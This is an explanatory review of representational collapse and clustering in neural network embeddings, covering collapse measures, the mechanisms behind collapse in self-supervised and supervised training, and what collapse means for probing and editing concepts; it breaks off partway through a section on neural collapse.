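# Representational collapse and clustering in learned embeddings, and what they mean for editing concepts

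## What does it mean for learned representations to collapse or cluster?

A neural network takes in a photograph, a word or a colour as a list of numbers, and each layer turns the list it receives into a new one. The list that a layer computes for an input is the input's representation at that layer. Researchers often call the list an "embedding" when it belongs to a single word or comes from an encoder, a network built to produce such lists for other programs to use. A list of 128 numbers is also a vector, a point in a space of 128 dimensions. Training moves these points until the network does well at its task.

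Learned representations need not fill the space available to them. They can end up in a thin slice of it, in a few tight clusters, or all at one point, and machine-learning researchers call several of these outcomes "collapse". "Concentration" is a more neutral word for representations that occupy a small part of the space, whatever the cause.

Collapse and clustering matter for control as well as accuracy, because one way to change what a trained network does is to edit its representations. In *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations*, Fraser and Wielopolski (December 2025) argue that representations learned without guidance cluster together and are then hard to edit. Testing this claim first requires some geometry.

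### Directions, probes and edits

Cosine similarity compares two vectors by direction alone. It is their dot product (the sum of their entry-by-entry products) divided by the product of their lengths. It equals 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular, and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

Some networks divide each representation by its length. This places every representation at distance 1 from the origin, on the unit hypersphere (the higher-dimensional version of a circle), and makes the cosine between two representations equal to their dot product. It also stops representations from shrinking towards zero, which is one form of collapse, but a network can still send every input to the same point on the sphere. Fraser and Wielopolski build this step into their network and write that it prevents collapse, which is true only of the shrinking.

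The covariance matrix describes how a cloud of representations is spread out. To compute it, we subtract the average representation from every point, which centers the cloud at the origin, and then average the product of each pair of coordinates, including each coordinate with itself. The matrix shows how much each coordinate varies and which coordinates vary together. Its eigenvectors are perpendicular axes fitted to the cloud, and each eigenvalue is the variance along its axis. A cigar-shaped cloud has one large eigenvalue and several small ones, whichever way it points. If two coordinates are exact copies of each other, each with variance 1, the eigenvalues are 2 and 0, because the points all lie on a line even though both coordinates vary.

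A concept direction is a direction along which representations change as a concept becomes more present. Researchers usually look for one with a linear probe. They freeze the network, collect its representations z for examples with and without the concept, and fit weights w and an offset b so that w·z + b is positive where the concept is present and negative where it is absent. If some w and b classify every example correctly, the concept is linearly separable, meaning that a flat boundary divides the examples with the concept from those without it. The vector w then serves as a candidate concept direction. Fraser and Wielopolski write that concept activation vectors, a well-known version of this method, need as few as thirty examples per concept.

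Two common edits use a concept direction. The first adds a steering vector to a language model's hidden states (its representations of single tokens, which are words or pieces of words, at some layer) while the model runs, to make a behaviour more or less likely. The second, projection removal, subtracts a representation's component along the concept direction. For a representation z and a direction v of length 1, the result is z − (z·v)v, so z = (0.6, 0.8) with v = (1, 0) becomes (0, 0.8). If a different concept also raises the first coordinate, the edit erases part of that concept too. Two concepts that share directions in this way are called entangled.

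### What counts as collapse

The simplest case is complete collapse, which *iQRL* (2024) defines as the encoder returning the same constant for every observation. The covariance matrix of the embeddings then has only zero eigenvalues, and later layers cannot recover any information that distinguishes the inputs.

In dimensional collapse, the representations still differ, but only along some of the available dimensions. *On the Role of the Projector in Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) describes this as a covariance matrix in which all but some number r of the eigenvalues are nearly zero. Checking coordinates one at a time will not reveal the collapse, because every coordinate can still have high variance, as *Understanding Collapse in Non-Contrastive Siamese Representation Learning* (2022) points out. This happens with the two copied coordinates above. The term "representational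 collapse" is used loosely. *Drive vs. Decay* (De Melo Costa, Ahn and colleagues, 2026), for example, uses it for convergence to either a trivial solution or a low-rank subspace.

Dimensional collapse loses information only if the missing directions would have carried something the remaining ones don't. A colour on a screen consists of three numbers, so an encoder for colours can confine its 128-dimensional output to three dimensions without losing anything. An encoder for photographs that did the same would almost certainly lose distinctions that some user needs. *iQRL* also cautions that dimensional collapse is not obviously a problem, since the purpose of learning representations is often to get a lower-dimensional description of the input.

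Neural collapse occurs in classifiers, networks that sort inputs into labelled classes. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, found that when training continues well past zero training error, the last-layer representations of each class converge on the class average. The class averages become equally distant from their common centre and separated by equal angles, with a cosine of −1/(C − 1) between any two of C classes. For ten classes, the cosine is −1/9, which is an angle of about 96 degrees. This is the widest separation a symmetric arrangement allows. In the limit, all members of a class have the same representation, so the layer retains only which class an input belongs to.

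Anisotropy means uneven use of directions. One source is a shared offset, in which the whole cloud sits far from the origin and all vectors point roughly the same way. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (2019) describes this "narrow cone" in language models. Subtracting the average removes the offset without losing information. The other source is unequal variance, where a few eigenvalues are much larger than the rest. The information survives as long as no eigenvalue is 0, because rescaling each axis can make all the variances equal. For example, eigenvalues of 9 and 1 become 1 and 1. Leznik (2026), in *Metric-Aware Principal Component Analysis (MAPCA)*, treats this operation, called whitening, as the far end of a scale that begins with the unaltered data. In practice, a direction with a very small eigenvalue may hold more noise than signal.

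In the mildest case, representations cluster by similarity, so related inputs lie near one another, as reds lie near oranges. This only rearranges information, in a useful way. Fraser and Wielopolski count the natural clustering of related concepts among the things their method can build on, so their complaint about representations that "cluster" must concern something stronger.

The similar terms "model collapse" and "mode collapse" concern a model's training data or output, not the geometry of its representations. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) describes model collapse as the decline of generative models as they train on more and more machine-made data. Mode collapse is a loss of variety in what a model generates, which *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (Springer, Advani and colleagues, 2026) measured in stories written by instruction-tuned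 language models.

### Measuring concentration

The most common measure is the average cosine similarity between randomly chosen representations. In *The Geometry of Low-Resource Language Representations*, Meyer and Buys (2026) compute it from 1,000 random token pairs per layer. A value near 1 suggests severe concentration, and one near 0 a healthy spread.

Average cosine mostly reflects where the cloud of vectors lies relative to the origin. For vectors of length 1, the average cosine over all pairs, including each vector paired with itself, equals the squared length of the average vector. The four points (11, 0), (9, 0), (10, 1) and (10, −1) have an average cosine above 0.99. Subtracting their mean, (10, 0), turns them into a small cross around the origin with an average cosine of 0, although the cloud's shape has not changed. Rudman, Gillman and colleagues (2021) made this objection in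 general form in *IsoScore*: average cosine approaches 1 when the mean lies far from the origin and 0 after centring, whatever the distribution looks like. They concluded that it does not measure isotropy, the even spread of variance over all dimensions.

The covariance spectrum, the list of the covariance matrix's eigenvalues from largest to smallest, avoids this weakness because computing a covariance includes centring the data. Jing, Vincent and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Dimensional Collapse in Contrastive Self-supervised Learning*, used it on SimCLR, a method that trains an image encoder without labels by matching altered copies of the same picture. They trained the encoder for 100 epochs on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, then computed the covariance matrix of its 128-dimensional embeddings on held-out images and plotted the singular values, which for a covariance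 matrix equal the eigenvalues. Some were zero, so the embeddings occupied fewer than 128 dimensions.

A whole spectrum is awkward to compare across networks, so researchers boil it down to a count of dimensions. Counting the non-zero eigenvalues gives the rank, but the rank goes up by one for any new eigenvalue, however tiny. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, work with a softer count, the participation ratio: the sum of the eigenvalues, squared, divided by the sum of their squares. For eigenvalues 9, 1, 0 and 0 this is

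(9 + 1 + 0 + 0)² / (9² + 1² + 0² + 0²) = 100 / 82 ≈ 1.2.

The participation ratio estimates how many dimensions a cloud of embeddings occupies by dividing the squared sum of its covariance eigenvalues by the sum of their squares. Four equal eigenvalues of 1 give 4² / 4 = 4, which counts all four dimensions. If the cloud extends in two directions but one of them holds nine tenths of the variance, the ratio is only about 1.2.

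Effective rank serves the same purpose using entropy. It is exp(−Σ p log p), where each p is one eigenvalue's share of the total. *The JEPA Paradox in Language* (2026) uses this version. De Melo Costa and colleagues apply the same formula to the singular values of the embedding matrix, which for centred data are proportional to the square roots of the eigenvalues. This choice can noticeably change the result. Rudman and colleagues' IsoScore, which runs from 0 to 1, simplifies algebraically to a rescaled participation ratio, (PR − 1)/(d − 1), where PR is the participation ratio and d is the number of dimensions.

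| Measure | Eigenvalues 9, 1, 0, 0 | Eigenvalues 1, 1, 1, 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Rank | 2 | 4 |
| Participation ratio | 1.22 | 4 |
| Effective rank from eigenvalues | 1.38 | 4 |
| Effective rank from singular values | 1.75 | 4 |
| IsoScore | 0.07 | 1 |

All five formulas give the same value for the even cloud but different values for the uneven one, so effective ranks from two papers can't be compared without checking that both use the same formula. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) notes that effective rank gives more weight to a long tail of small eigenvalues than the participation ratio does.

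Testing too few inputs can also make a network's representations look collapsed when they are not. Chun and colleagues show that the usual estimate of the participation ratio is too low on small samples. Under mild assumptions, the reciprocal of the estimate is roughly the sum of the reciprocals of the number of inputs, the number of neurons recorded, and the true value. With 100 inputs and a very large number of neurons, a cloud whose true dimensionality is 100 will appear to have about 50 dimensions.

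Average cosine can also change greatly in a real model while a spectral measure stays almost the same. Meyer and Buys continued training Qwen3 8B, an open language model, on African languages with an added penalty on cosine similarity. Averaged over ten languages, the final layer's mean cosine was 0.69 lower than in the original model, a large change on that scale, but IsoScore was unchanged to three decimal places.

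Both kinds of measure can miss neural collapse. Suppose ten equally large classes have each shrunk to a point, in the symmetric arrangement that Papyan and colleagues describe. A random pair of examples shares a class one time in ten, with a cosine of 1, and otherwise has a cosine of −1/9, so the average is exactly 0. The participation ratio is 9, the maximum for ten points. In *Beyond Coordinate Gauge* (2026), three ten-class networks had an effective rank of about 7 to 8 before neural collapse began, and about the same after it crossed the paper's threshold. Detecting the loss of variation within classes requires measuring the covariance within each class, and therefore requires labels.

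There is also no agreed threshold below which a network counts as collapsed. *SADL* (2026) reports that exact zeros are rare in practice and that training more often produces a concentrated spectrum than a constant output. One of its exploratory checks flagged runs whose effective rank fell below half that of a healthy run at the same stage. Its stricter statistical test for a drop in rank does not require the network to perform any worse on its task.

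### The claim under test

Without guidance, Fraser and Wielopolski write, representations "cluster in small regions of the hypersphere", and the outcome is "inseparable embeddings that resist intervention". They offer no citation for this. It serves to motivate a spreading term, a part of the training loss that rewards representations for being apart or for filling the space. The sentence runs together three claims that could be true or false separately:

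1. Training without a spreading term concentrates representations.
2. Concentration makes concepts inseparable.
3. Inseparable concepts resist editing.

The first is a claim about training, and the answer may well depend on what the network is trained to do. The second is about geometry, but the paper does not define "inseparable". Linear separability is the natural candidate, since probes and projection removal both rely on flat boundaries and straight directions. The third is about editing, which can fail by leaving the concept in place or by removing it and damaging others. A space could be prone to one of these failures and not the other.

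"Without guidance" is also ambiguous. It can mean training without a spreading term, which is the subject of the surrounding paragraph in the paper, or training without concept labels, which are the guidance the paper's title refers to. Methods often have one without the other. SimCLR uses no labels, but its loss pushes the embeddings of different images apart, while an ordinary classifier has a label for every example and no separate spreading term. Fraser and Wielopolski's method uses both, with repulsion between all examples and labels for fewer than one in a thousand, so a clean edit in their network does not by itself show which of the two made it possible.

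## Why does training on matching pairs collapse representations?

Concentration is most extreme in joint-embedding training, which uses unlabelled photographs. A program makes two altered copies of a photograph, known as views, by cropping it at random, shifting its colours or blurring it. An encoder computes an embedding for each view, and the loss gets smaller as the two embeddings get closer. When training works, the encoder keeps what the views have in common, such as the dog in the picture, and drops what the alterations changed, such as the dog's position and the tint of the light.

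An encoder can match two views of a photograph perfectly by returning the same output for every photograph. *Exploring Simple Siamese Representation Learning* (Chen and He, 2020) uses the negative cosine similarity of two outputs as its loss, which has a minimum of −1. An encoder that returns the same vector c for every input reaches −1 on every pair, because the cosine of c with itself is 1. A real network does this if the weights of its last layer are zero and only the offset remains. An ideal encoder, which gives each photograph its own vector and keeps that vector fixed across views, also reaches −1, so the loss does not favour it over the constant encoder.

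Collapsed and uncollapsed solutions can reach the same loss, so Chen and He ran an experiment to see which one training finds. They trained ResNet-50, a standard image network, on ImageNet for 100 epochs, and in one version training could freely adjust the outputs for both views. The loss dropped to −1 almost at once, and the standard deviation of the output coordinates across images fell to zero. A linear classifier on top of the frozen encoder then scored 0.1% on ImageNet's thousand categories, the same as guessing. A diverging run could also score 0.1%, as Chen and He point out, so the zero standard deviation is better evidence of complete collapse.

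### Pushing different photographs apart

Contrastive methods rule out the constant by changing the task. The encoder must now make a view's embedding more similar to its partner's than to the embeddings of other photographs, which researchers call negatives. The usual loss is InfoNCE. For one view it is

−log [ exp(s₊/τ) / (exp(s₊/τ) + Σ exp(sⱼ/τ)) ],

where s₊ is the cosine similarity to the partner, sⱼ is the similarity to the j-th negative, and τ (the temperature) is a small positive number that controls how much the closest negatives count. Suppose there are 255 negatives. A constant encoder makes all 256 similarities equal, and the loss is log 256 ≈ 5.5, which is what random guessing would give. If the partner has a cosine of 1 and every negative a cosine of 0, then with τ = 0.1 the loss is about 0.01. The constant is no longer a minimum.

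Negatives spread the embeddings out, but using them takes a lot of computation. Grill, Strub and colleagues (2020), in *Bootstrap Your Own Latent*, note that contrastive methods typically compare each view with many others to find some close enough to make the task hard. SimCLR draws its negatives from the current batch and, according to Chen and He, needs batches of around 4,096 images to work well. These computational demands were one reason to look for a method without negatives.

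### Matching without negatives

Grill and colleagues started from the odd result that a network trained to predict the outputs of a random, untrained network learns better representations than the random network has. A linear classifier reached only 1.4% accuracy on ImageNet using the random network's representations, but 18.8% using the trained network's. The targets could not collapse because the random network's weights stayed fixed.

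BYOL turns this into a continuous process. An online network learns by gradient descent to predict the vectors produced by a target network. The target's weights are a slow moving average of the online network's weights. Early in training, each step keeps 99.6% of the old target weights and mixes in 0.4% of the online ones. A predictor and a stop-gradient also make the two branches unequal. The predictor is a small extra network on the online side that takes the online embedding of one view and predicts the target embedding of the other. The stop-gradient treats the target embedding as a fixed vector, so the loss only moves the online output towards the target. BYOL reached 74.3% accuracy on ImageNet with a ResNet-50.

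Constant outputs would still minimise BYOL's loss. Grill and colleagues argue that training need not end there, because the target weights follow a moving average of the online weights and not the gradient, so BYOL as a whole doesn't perform gradient descent on any single loss. They also argue that if the predictor is always optimal for the current embeddings, the loss equals the variance in the target that the online embedding leaves unexplained. If the target outputs +1 for half the photographs and −1 for the other half, the best prediction from a constant online embedding is 0, with a mean squared error of 1. An online embedding that differs between the two halves reduces the error to 0. As long as the target varies, discarding information from the online embedding cannot reduce the loss. Once the target is constant too, the error is 0 and no update moves the network out of that state,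 so collapse remains possible. Grill and colleagues hypothesise that the collapsed state is unstable, and none of their BYOL runs ended in it.

Chen and He then removed the moving average. Their method, SimSiam, uses the same encoder for both views and keeps only the predictor and the stop-gradient. It reached 67.7% on ImageNet after 100 epochs. Without the stop-gradient it collapsed to the 0.1% described above, and without the predictor it also scored 0.1%. (BYOL had likewise failed without its moving average at first, at 0.3%, until a tenfold increase in the predictor's learning rate brought it to 66.9%.)

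SimSiam averages two losses, one that predicts the second view from the first and one that does the reverse. Without a predictor, the stop-gradient removes the second view's share of the gradient from one loss and the first view's share from the other. The remaining shares add up to half the gradient of the plain matching loss, so the encoder still collapses.

The predictor also has to process the output of the branch being trained. In *How Does SimSiam Avoid Collapse Without Negative Samples?*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) tested a version of SimSiam in which the predictor processes the fixed target instead. It collapsed to 1% accuracy, compared with 66.62% for standard SimSiam.

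In *Understanding self-supervised Learning Dynamics without Contrastive Pairs*, Tian, Chen and Ganguli (2021) worked out a theory for linear networks. During training, the predictor and the correlation matrix of its inputs come to share eigenvectors, after which each direction evolves more or less separately. Weight decay (a steady shrinking of all weights) and the moving average both help this alignment, but too much weight decay weakens the learned features and can shrink them to zero. The theory also gave a way to set a linear predictor directly instead of training it by gradient descent, which worked better on STL-10, a small image collection.

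BYOL and SimSiam are evidence against the broadest reading of Fraser and Wielopolski's first claim, that training without a spreading term concentrates representations. SimSiam has no such term, but in Chen and He's main run the standard deviation of its normalised outputs stayed close to 1/√d (about 0.022 for SimSiam's 2,048 dimensions), the value for vectors scattered evenly in all d directions.

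That coordinate-by-coordinate check misses dimensional collapse, which *Understanding Collapse in Non-Contrastive Siamese Representation Learning* found in smaller networks. When a SimSiam ResNet-18 was trained on 5% or more of ImageNet, roughly 80 of the 512 singular values of its representations were zero. When it was trained on 1%, it showed no collapse. With the full dataset, its accuracy was 30.0%, compared with 68.1% for a ResNet-50. The training loss alone doesn't reveal this problem, because a collapsed representation is easier to predict, so a low loss can mean either good features or missing ones. Across 22 networks, the loss alone explained 6% of the variation in accuracy and a measure of collapse alone explained 21%, but together they explained 95%. The stop-gradient prevents complete collapse in these networks, but they can still lose dimensions when they are small for their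 data.

### Why a few ambiguous examples are enough

None of this explains why plain matching drifts to the constant encoder when an ideal encoder would do equally well. *A Minimal Model of Representation Collapse* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) offers an explanation using a model that has no network and updates the embeddings directly. The model has n classes with N examples each. Each example has an embedding u, each class has a trainable label embedding v, and the loss is the squared distance between each example's embedding and its label's. The label embedding acts as the second view, so if each data point is its own class, the model reduces to ordinary two-view matching.

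When every example belongs clearly to one class, the classes don't interact. The examples of class i and their label meet at a weighted average of where they began,

vᵢ(∞) = (N ūᵢ(0) + vᵢ(0)) / (N + 1),

where ūᵢ(0) is the average starting position of the examples. Different classes start in different places, so they end in different places. The loss is then zero and all movement stops. "No collapse" is a modest result here, though. If all the starting positions are independent random draws with the same spread, an average of 1,001 of them has only about 1/32 of that spread. The simulations behave accordingly: the distances between classes fall quickly and then level off at small values above zero.

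Yao and colleagues then add what they call frustration. A fraction r of the examples has to match all n labels at once, as an unreadable digit might. Such an example settles at the average of the labels, v̄, and pulls each label towards that average. At rest, every label must satisfy

vᵢ = (1 − r)vᵢ + r v̄,

which rearranges to r(vᵢ − v̄) = 0. For any r above zero, however small, all the labels end up at the same point.

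The size of r affects only how long this takes. Examples approach their labels at some rate γ, while the labels approach one another at a rate of about γr when N is large. With 5% of examples frustrated, the labels approach one another about twenty times more slowly than examples approach their labels. A network should therefore improve quickly and get worse later. Yao and colleagues saw this in real networks trained on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes). Accuracy on the training set rose, then fell, while the loss kept decreasing.

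So the ideal encoder and the constant both achieve zero loss only if the ideal encoder is achievable. If some examples cannot match their targets, only the constant can bring the loss to zero. Yao and colleagues list label noise, imperfect data and limited network capacity among the sources of frustration. Limited capacity may be why SimSiam lost dimensions in small networks, though nobody has tested that connection directly.

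The result for perfectly classifiable data also depends on the embeddings being free to move. In a second model, Yao and colleagues compute the embeddings with a linear layer, which generally cannot place every example exactly on its label. Multiplying all embeddings by a factor k below 1 multiplies the squared loss by k², so training can lower the remaining loss by shrinking them all, even when r = 0. Shrinking preserves the relative distances between embeddings and the angles between them, so it would not lower a loss based on cosine similarity.

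To study the stop-gradient, Yao and colleagues add a linear map W that plays the role of SimSiam's predictor. They assume that W has no zero eigenvalues. Without a stop-gradient, the map makes no difference to the outcome, and for any r above zero every resting state has all labels at one point. With a stop-gradient, the labels at rest satisfy

(W² − (1 − r)I) vᵢ = r v̄,

where I is the identity matrix. This allows two kinds of direction. Where W² has eigenvalue 1, the equation becomes vᵢ = v̄, and the labels coincide. Where it has eigenvalue 1 − r, the left side is zero, so the labels may differ as long as they average to zero. In the simulations, the eigenvalues of W² gathered near 1 and 1 − r after training, with some near 0.

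In this model, the stop-gradient therefore prevents complete collapse, but the representation still loses some dimensions, much as in the small SimSiam networks. On MNIST, it kept training accuracy high and the closest pair of labels apart for 200 epochs, while the version without it declined. Yao and colleagues caution that random fluctuations in ordinary training could still cause a single run to collapse. Their model also leaves out weight decay, which plays a real role according to Tian and colleagues.

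### How contrastive training loses dimensions

Negatives raise the loss for complete collapse, but the embeddings can still fail to fill the whole space, as the zeros in SimCLR's ImageNet spectrum showed. Jing and colleagues derive two ways this can happen in linear networks trained with infinitely small steps.

Take a single layer, z = Wx, where the alterations add noise to the input x. Under InfoNCE, the weights change according to

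dW/dt = WX,

where X is one covariance matrix minus another. The first describes how different photographs differ from one another, and the second how two views of the same photograph differ. Both are weighted averages in which the weights depend on the current similarities, so X changes during training. If we hold it fixed, the solution is W(t) = W(0) exp(Xt), and the weights along an eigenvector of X with eigenvalue λ change by a factor of e^(λt).

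Suppose the photographs have variance 1 in each of two directions, while the alterations have variance 0 in one and 2 in the other. The eigenvalues of X are then 1 and −1. At time 3, the weights in the first direction have grown by a factor of 20, and those in the second have shrunk by the same factor. The weights will decay towards zero in any direction where the alterations vary more than the photographs. For example, if a program shifts colours more than real photographs differ in colour, the layer will stop responding to colour. Jing and colleagues confirmed the effect in a simulated layer with 16 inputs by adding noise to a block of eight of them. When the noise was strong, some singular values of the weights vanished.

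The same equation describes plain matching, which uses no negatives. The covariance between photographs drops out, leaving only the negative term of X. W then shrinks in every direction that the alterations affect, and it goes to zero if they affect all directions. In this linear setting, complete collapse and the dimensional collapse caused by strong alterations are the same process, and negatives prevent it only in directions where photographs differ more than views do.

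The other mechanism needs no strong alterations, but it does need at least two layers. Let z = W₂W₁x, and let all eigenvalues of X be positive, so that a single layer would lose nothing. The signal that trains each layer passes through the other one, so a direction that is weak in one layer learns slowly in both. Jing and colleagues show that the singular vectors of the two matrices line up during training, with each direction of the first layer feeding the matching direction of the second. After that, the singular values σ₁ and σ₂ of a matched pair follow

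dσ₁/dt = σ₁σ₂²x and dσ₂/dt = σ₂σ₁²x,

where x is now the strength of X along that direction. If the two start out equal, they stay equal, and the equations reduce to dσ/dt = xσ³. Growth is proportional to the cube of the current value. The solution is

σ(t) = σ₀ / √(1 − 2xσ₀²t).

The table compares two directions with starting values of 0.5 and 0.1, holding X fixed at strength 1.

| | Start | One layer, time 1.9 | Two layers, time 1.9 |
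|---|---|---|---|
| Strong direction | 0.5 | 3.34 | 2.24 |
| Weak direction | 0.1 | 0.67 | 0.10 |
| Ratio | 5 | 5 | 22 |

With one layer, both directions grow by the same factor, so their ratio stays at 5. With two layers, the strong direction more than quadruples while the weak one hardly changes. The gap is much wider in the embeddings because the signal passes through both layers, and variance is proportional to the square of the resulting signal's size. If the inputs have equal variance in the two directions, the embeddings have more than 200,000 times as much variance in the strong direction as in the weak one.

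The formula gives an infinite value for the strong direction at time 2 because it holds X fixed. In real training, X shrinks as the photographs separate, since its weights go to pairs that still look similar. Growth therefore slows, and the weak direction can remain close to where it started.

Jing and colleagues describe both outcomes as low-rank, but in the equations, strong alterations drive a weak direction towards zero, whereas depth only makes it lag behind the others with a small variance. A concept in a direction weakened by depth may therefore still be there to find and edit. In further simulations, adding layers produced more collapsed dimensions, including in networks with a simple nonlinearity between the layers. The ImageNet spectrum is compatible with either mechanism, so it cannot show on its own which one caused the collapse.

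### Steps that are too large

Real training takes finite steps, and Li, Nguyen and Pimentel-Alarcón (2025) argue in *Semi-Supervised Contrastive Learning with Orthonormal Prototypes* that large steps are a separate cause of collapse. InfoNCE compares embeddings only by their angles. Its gradient is zero when all embeddings are identical or lie on one line through the origin, so once training reaches such a state, the loss does not move it out.

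Li and colleagues call this a local optimum. That claim is too strong for identical embeddings, because the loss there equals its random-guessing value and even a slight separation between photographs would lower it. Small steps would move training away from such a point. Li and colleagues are concerned that large steps can lead training into it, as the repulsion between photographs overshoots and shifts all their embeddings in one direction.

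To isolate the repulsion, Li and colleagues simulated 50 random points in 50 dimensions, with a temperature τ of 0.1. Each point stood for a photograph whose two views had already merged. At learning rates of 0.01 and 0.1, the points spread out fairly evenly, but at a rate of 1 they ended up on a line. The paper also bounds the length of the average embedding after one step. The bound contains the factor |1 − 2η/τ|, where η is the learning rate, so it is smallest at η = τ/2, or 0.05 in this simulation.

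The simulation shows that repulsion can cause collapse as well as prevent it. The formula is harder to use because it limits an upper bound over a single step, so a learning rate outside the recommended range may still be safe. It also assumes that each step moves the embeddings directly, whereas a network's learning rate applies to its weights. Jing and colleagues trained SimCLR at a rate of 4.8, with an optimiser that rescales the step for each layer, and their embeddings lost some dimensions but did not end up on a line.

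### What the projector absorbs

In SimCLR, a small network called the projector turns the encoder's 2,048-dimensional representation into a 128-dimensional embedding, and the loss compares these embeddings, not the encoder's output. After training, users discard the projector and keep the encoder, so the collapsed 128-dimensional spectrum comes from a layer they no longer use.

In the original SimCLR paper, *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020) found that a nonlinear projector raised accuracy by more than ten points compared with using none. With the projector in place, the layer before it also gave accuracy more than ten points higher than the layer after it. They conjectured that the contrastive loss discards information and that a projector lets the encoder retain more of it.

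Jing and colleagues examined the spectra of the encoder's 2,048-dimensional representations and found dimensional collapse without a projector but not with one. ImageNet accuracy was 66.5% with a two-layer nonlinear projector, 61.1% with a single linear layer and 51.5% with none.

Their theory predicts that a linear projector helps only through its unequal singular values, because the encoder can learn any rotation for itself. When they forced all the singular values to 1, the projector gave 52.2%, hardly better than no projector. A fixed linear projector that passed on only some directions gave 62.3%, better than a trained linear one. Their DirectCLR method, which drops the projector and applies the loss to a fixed subset of the encoder's coordinates, reached 62.7%. These results support the theory for linear projectors. The nonlinear projector still did best, and Jing and colleagues say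 that their theory does not fully explain why.

*On the Role of the Projector in Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning* (September 2026) compares the spectra of successive layers in networks trained with and without a projector, and finds that the layer feeding the loss function was the main one that lost rank. This was the projector's last layer, or the encoder's last layer if there was no projector. In the second case, the encoder's last layer acted as a projector, and the spectrum of the layer before it hardly changed. Barlow Twins, whose loss function directly discourages correlated coordinates, also collapsed without a projector, and more severely than SimCLR.

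If the damage is confined to one layer, protecting that layer should help. The paper tests this with a penalty that keeps the rows of the last layer's weight matrix perpendicular and of length 1. Without a projector, the penalty raised accuracy on ImageNet100, a 100-category subset of ImageNet, from 45.82% to 46.82%. An existing method that applies a similar penalty to the whole encoder lowered it to 44.68%.

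These gains are much smaller than those from a projector. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories of small photographs, SimCLR scored 56.3% with a projector and 52.8% without one, and the penalty recovered only 0.3 of the missing 3.5 points. Shrinking weights in the last layer therefore can't fully explain the collapse. The paper's linear analysis allows for other causes, such as weights that are large enough but point in directions where the layer's input barely varies. The paper leaves the underlying cause to future work.

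For editing, where the collapse occurs matters more than the size of the gains. Earlier layers may not have collapsed even when the output layer has, so the spectrum of the embeddings is poor evidence about the representations one or two layers before them.

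## What do class labels do to the differences within a class?

A classifier that gave every photograph the same representation would have to give every photograph the same label. It needs only one constant representation per class, however, and a classifier undergoing neural collapse approaches that state. Papyan and colleagues observed this in three families of networks on seven image datasets. As the collapse progressed, the final layer's weight vector for each class came to point along that class's average representation, and the network then in effect picked the class with the nearest average.

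A short calculation gives the spacing between classes. If K class vectors have length 1, add up to zero and all have the same cosine c with one another, the squared length of their sum is K + K(K − 1)c = 0, so c = −1/(K − 1). For three classes, c is −0.5 and the vectors point to the corners of an equilateral triangle. The general arrangement is called a simplex. No set of K unit vectors has a lower average cosine between pairs, because the squared length of a sum can't be negative.

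Abrahao (2026) points out in *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* that centring alone produces the same average cosine. If we subtract the mean from K vectors and the results have equal lengths, their average pairwise cosine is −1/(K − 1) however they are arranged. Evidence for a simplex therefore has to come from the individual cosines, which must all be equal. Papyan and colleagues checked this and found that the angles between pairs of classes became more equal during training.

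### Why one point per class lowers the loss

Most classifiers train on the cross-entropy loss. The final layer computes a score for each class, the dot product of the representation h with that class's weight vector. If s is the score of the correct class and the sⱼ are the scores of the others, the loss for one example is

−log [ exp(s) / (exp(s) + Σ exp(sⱼ)) ].

Cross-entropy loss stays above zero even when the correct class has the highest score, so training can keep lowering it after the network classifies every training example correctly. For instance, three classes might have weight vectors of length 1, 120 degrees apart, and an input might have a representation of length 2. If the representation points along the weight vector of its own class, the scores are 2, −1 and −1, and the loss is 0.095. If it points 30 degrees to one side, the network still classifies the input correctly, but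 the loss roughly doubles to 0.189.

A difference that does not affect the final layer's scores would still make h longer, and weight decay discourages unneeded length. With the final layer fixed and a small penalty on the length of h, the loss has exactly one minimum for each label. If the network is flexible enough to place every training example freely, an assumption theorists call the unconstrained features model, it will send all members of a class to that class's minimum. *Feature Collapse* (Laurent, von Brecht and Bresson, 2023) describes a series of papers proving that, under this assumption, the class points also take maximally opposed directions. *Neural Collapse is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers* (2025) makes the corresponding claim for two standard architectures.

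The supervised contrastive loss also removes the differences within a class, and does so more directly. It treats any two examples with the same label as a matching pair. *Perfectly Balanced* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2022) analyses a version in which only examples from other classes serve as negatives. Nothing in this version pushes examples of the same class apart, so the best solution gives them all the same representation. *Dissecting Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2021) shows that at the lowest possible loss the representations sit at the corners of a simplex.

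### Which concepts survive

*Structure Before Collapse* (Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis, 2026) illustrates the consequences with an artificial language. Each input names a shade of a colour and a variant of a shape, such as dark red and small circle, plus an identifying number. A small transformer (the type of network behind most language models) has to output one of eight labels, such as "red circle".

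Dark red and light red share the label "red". After full collapse, the two shades have the same representation at the last layer, so a linear probe can't tell them apart there and projection removal has no difference between them to subtract.

Redness is different, because it covers four whole labels. In a simplex of eight points, any two have a cosine of −1/7. The sum of the four red points has a dot product of 1 − 3/7 = 4/7 with each red point and −4/7 with each blue one, so a flat boundary separates red from blue. The same construction works for any grouping of the classes, including a meaningless one. Neural collapse therefore makes any union of classes easy to separate, but erases concepts that vary only within classes.

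Similarity between classes disappears too. In a perfect simplex, a red circle is no closer to a red square than to a blue star. Zhao and colleagues found that early in training, inputs that shared a colour or a shape had similar representations. By epoch 10,000, the representations had moved towards depending only on the label, most clearly in the larger models. Traces of shared meaning could still remain in earlier layers.

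Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022) quantify the loss of within-class differences for new inputs in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*. Suppose a network learns to sort images of ten equally common kinds into animals and objects, and it maps every new image to one of two points. A second classifier that sees only these points can correctly name at most one kind per point, so its accuracy on the ten kinds cannot exceed 20%.

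### Collapse on training data and on new data

Real networks do not reach the limit where differences within a class vanish. Hui and colleagues trained standard image networks on five datasets until the loss was close to zero, then divided the variance within classes by the variance between class averages. This ratio fell towards zero on training images in many but not all cases, and it never became negligible on test images.

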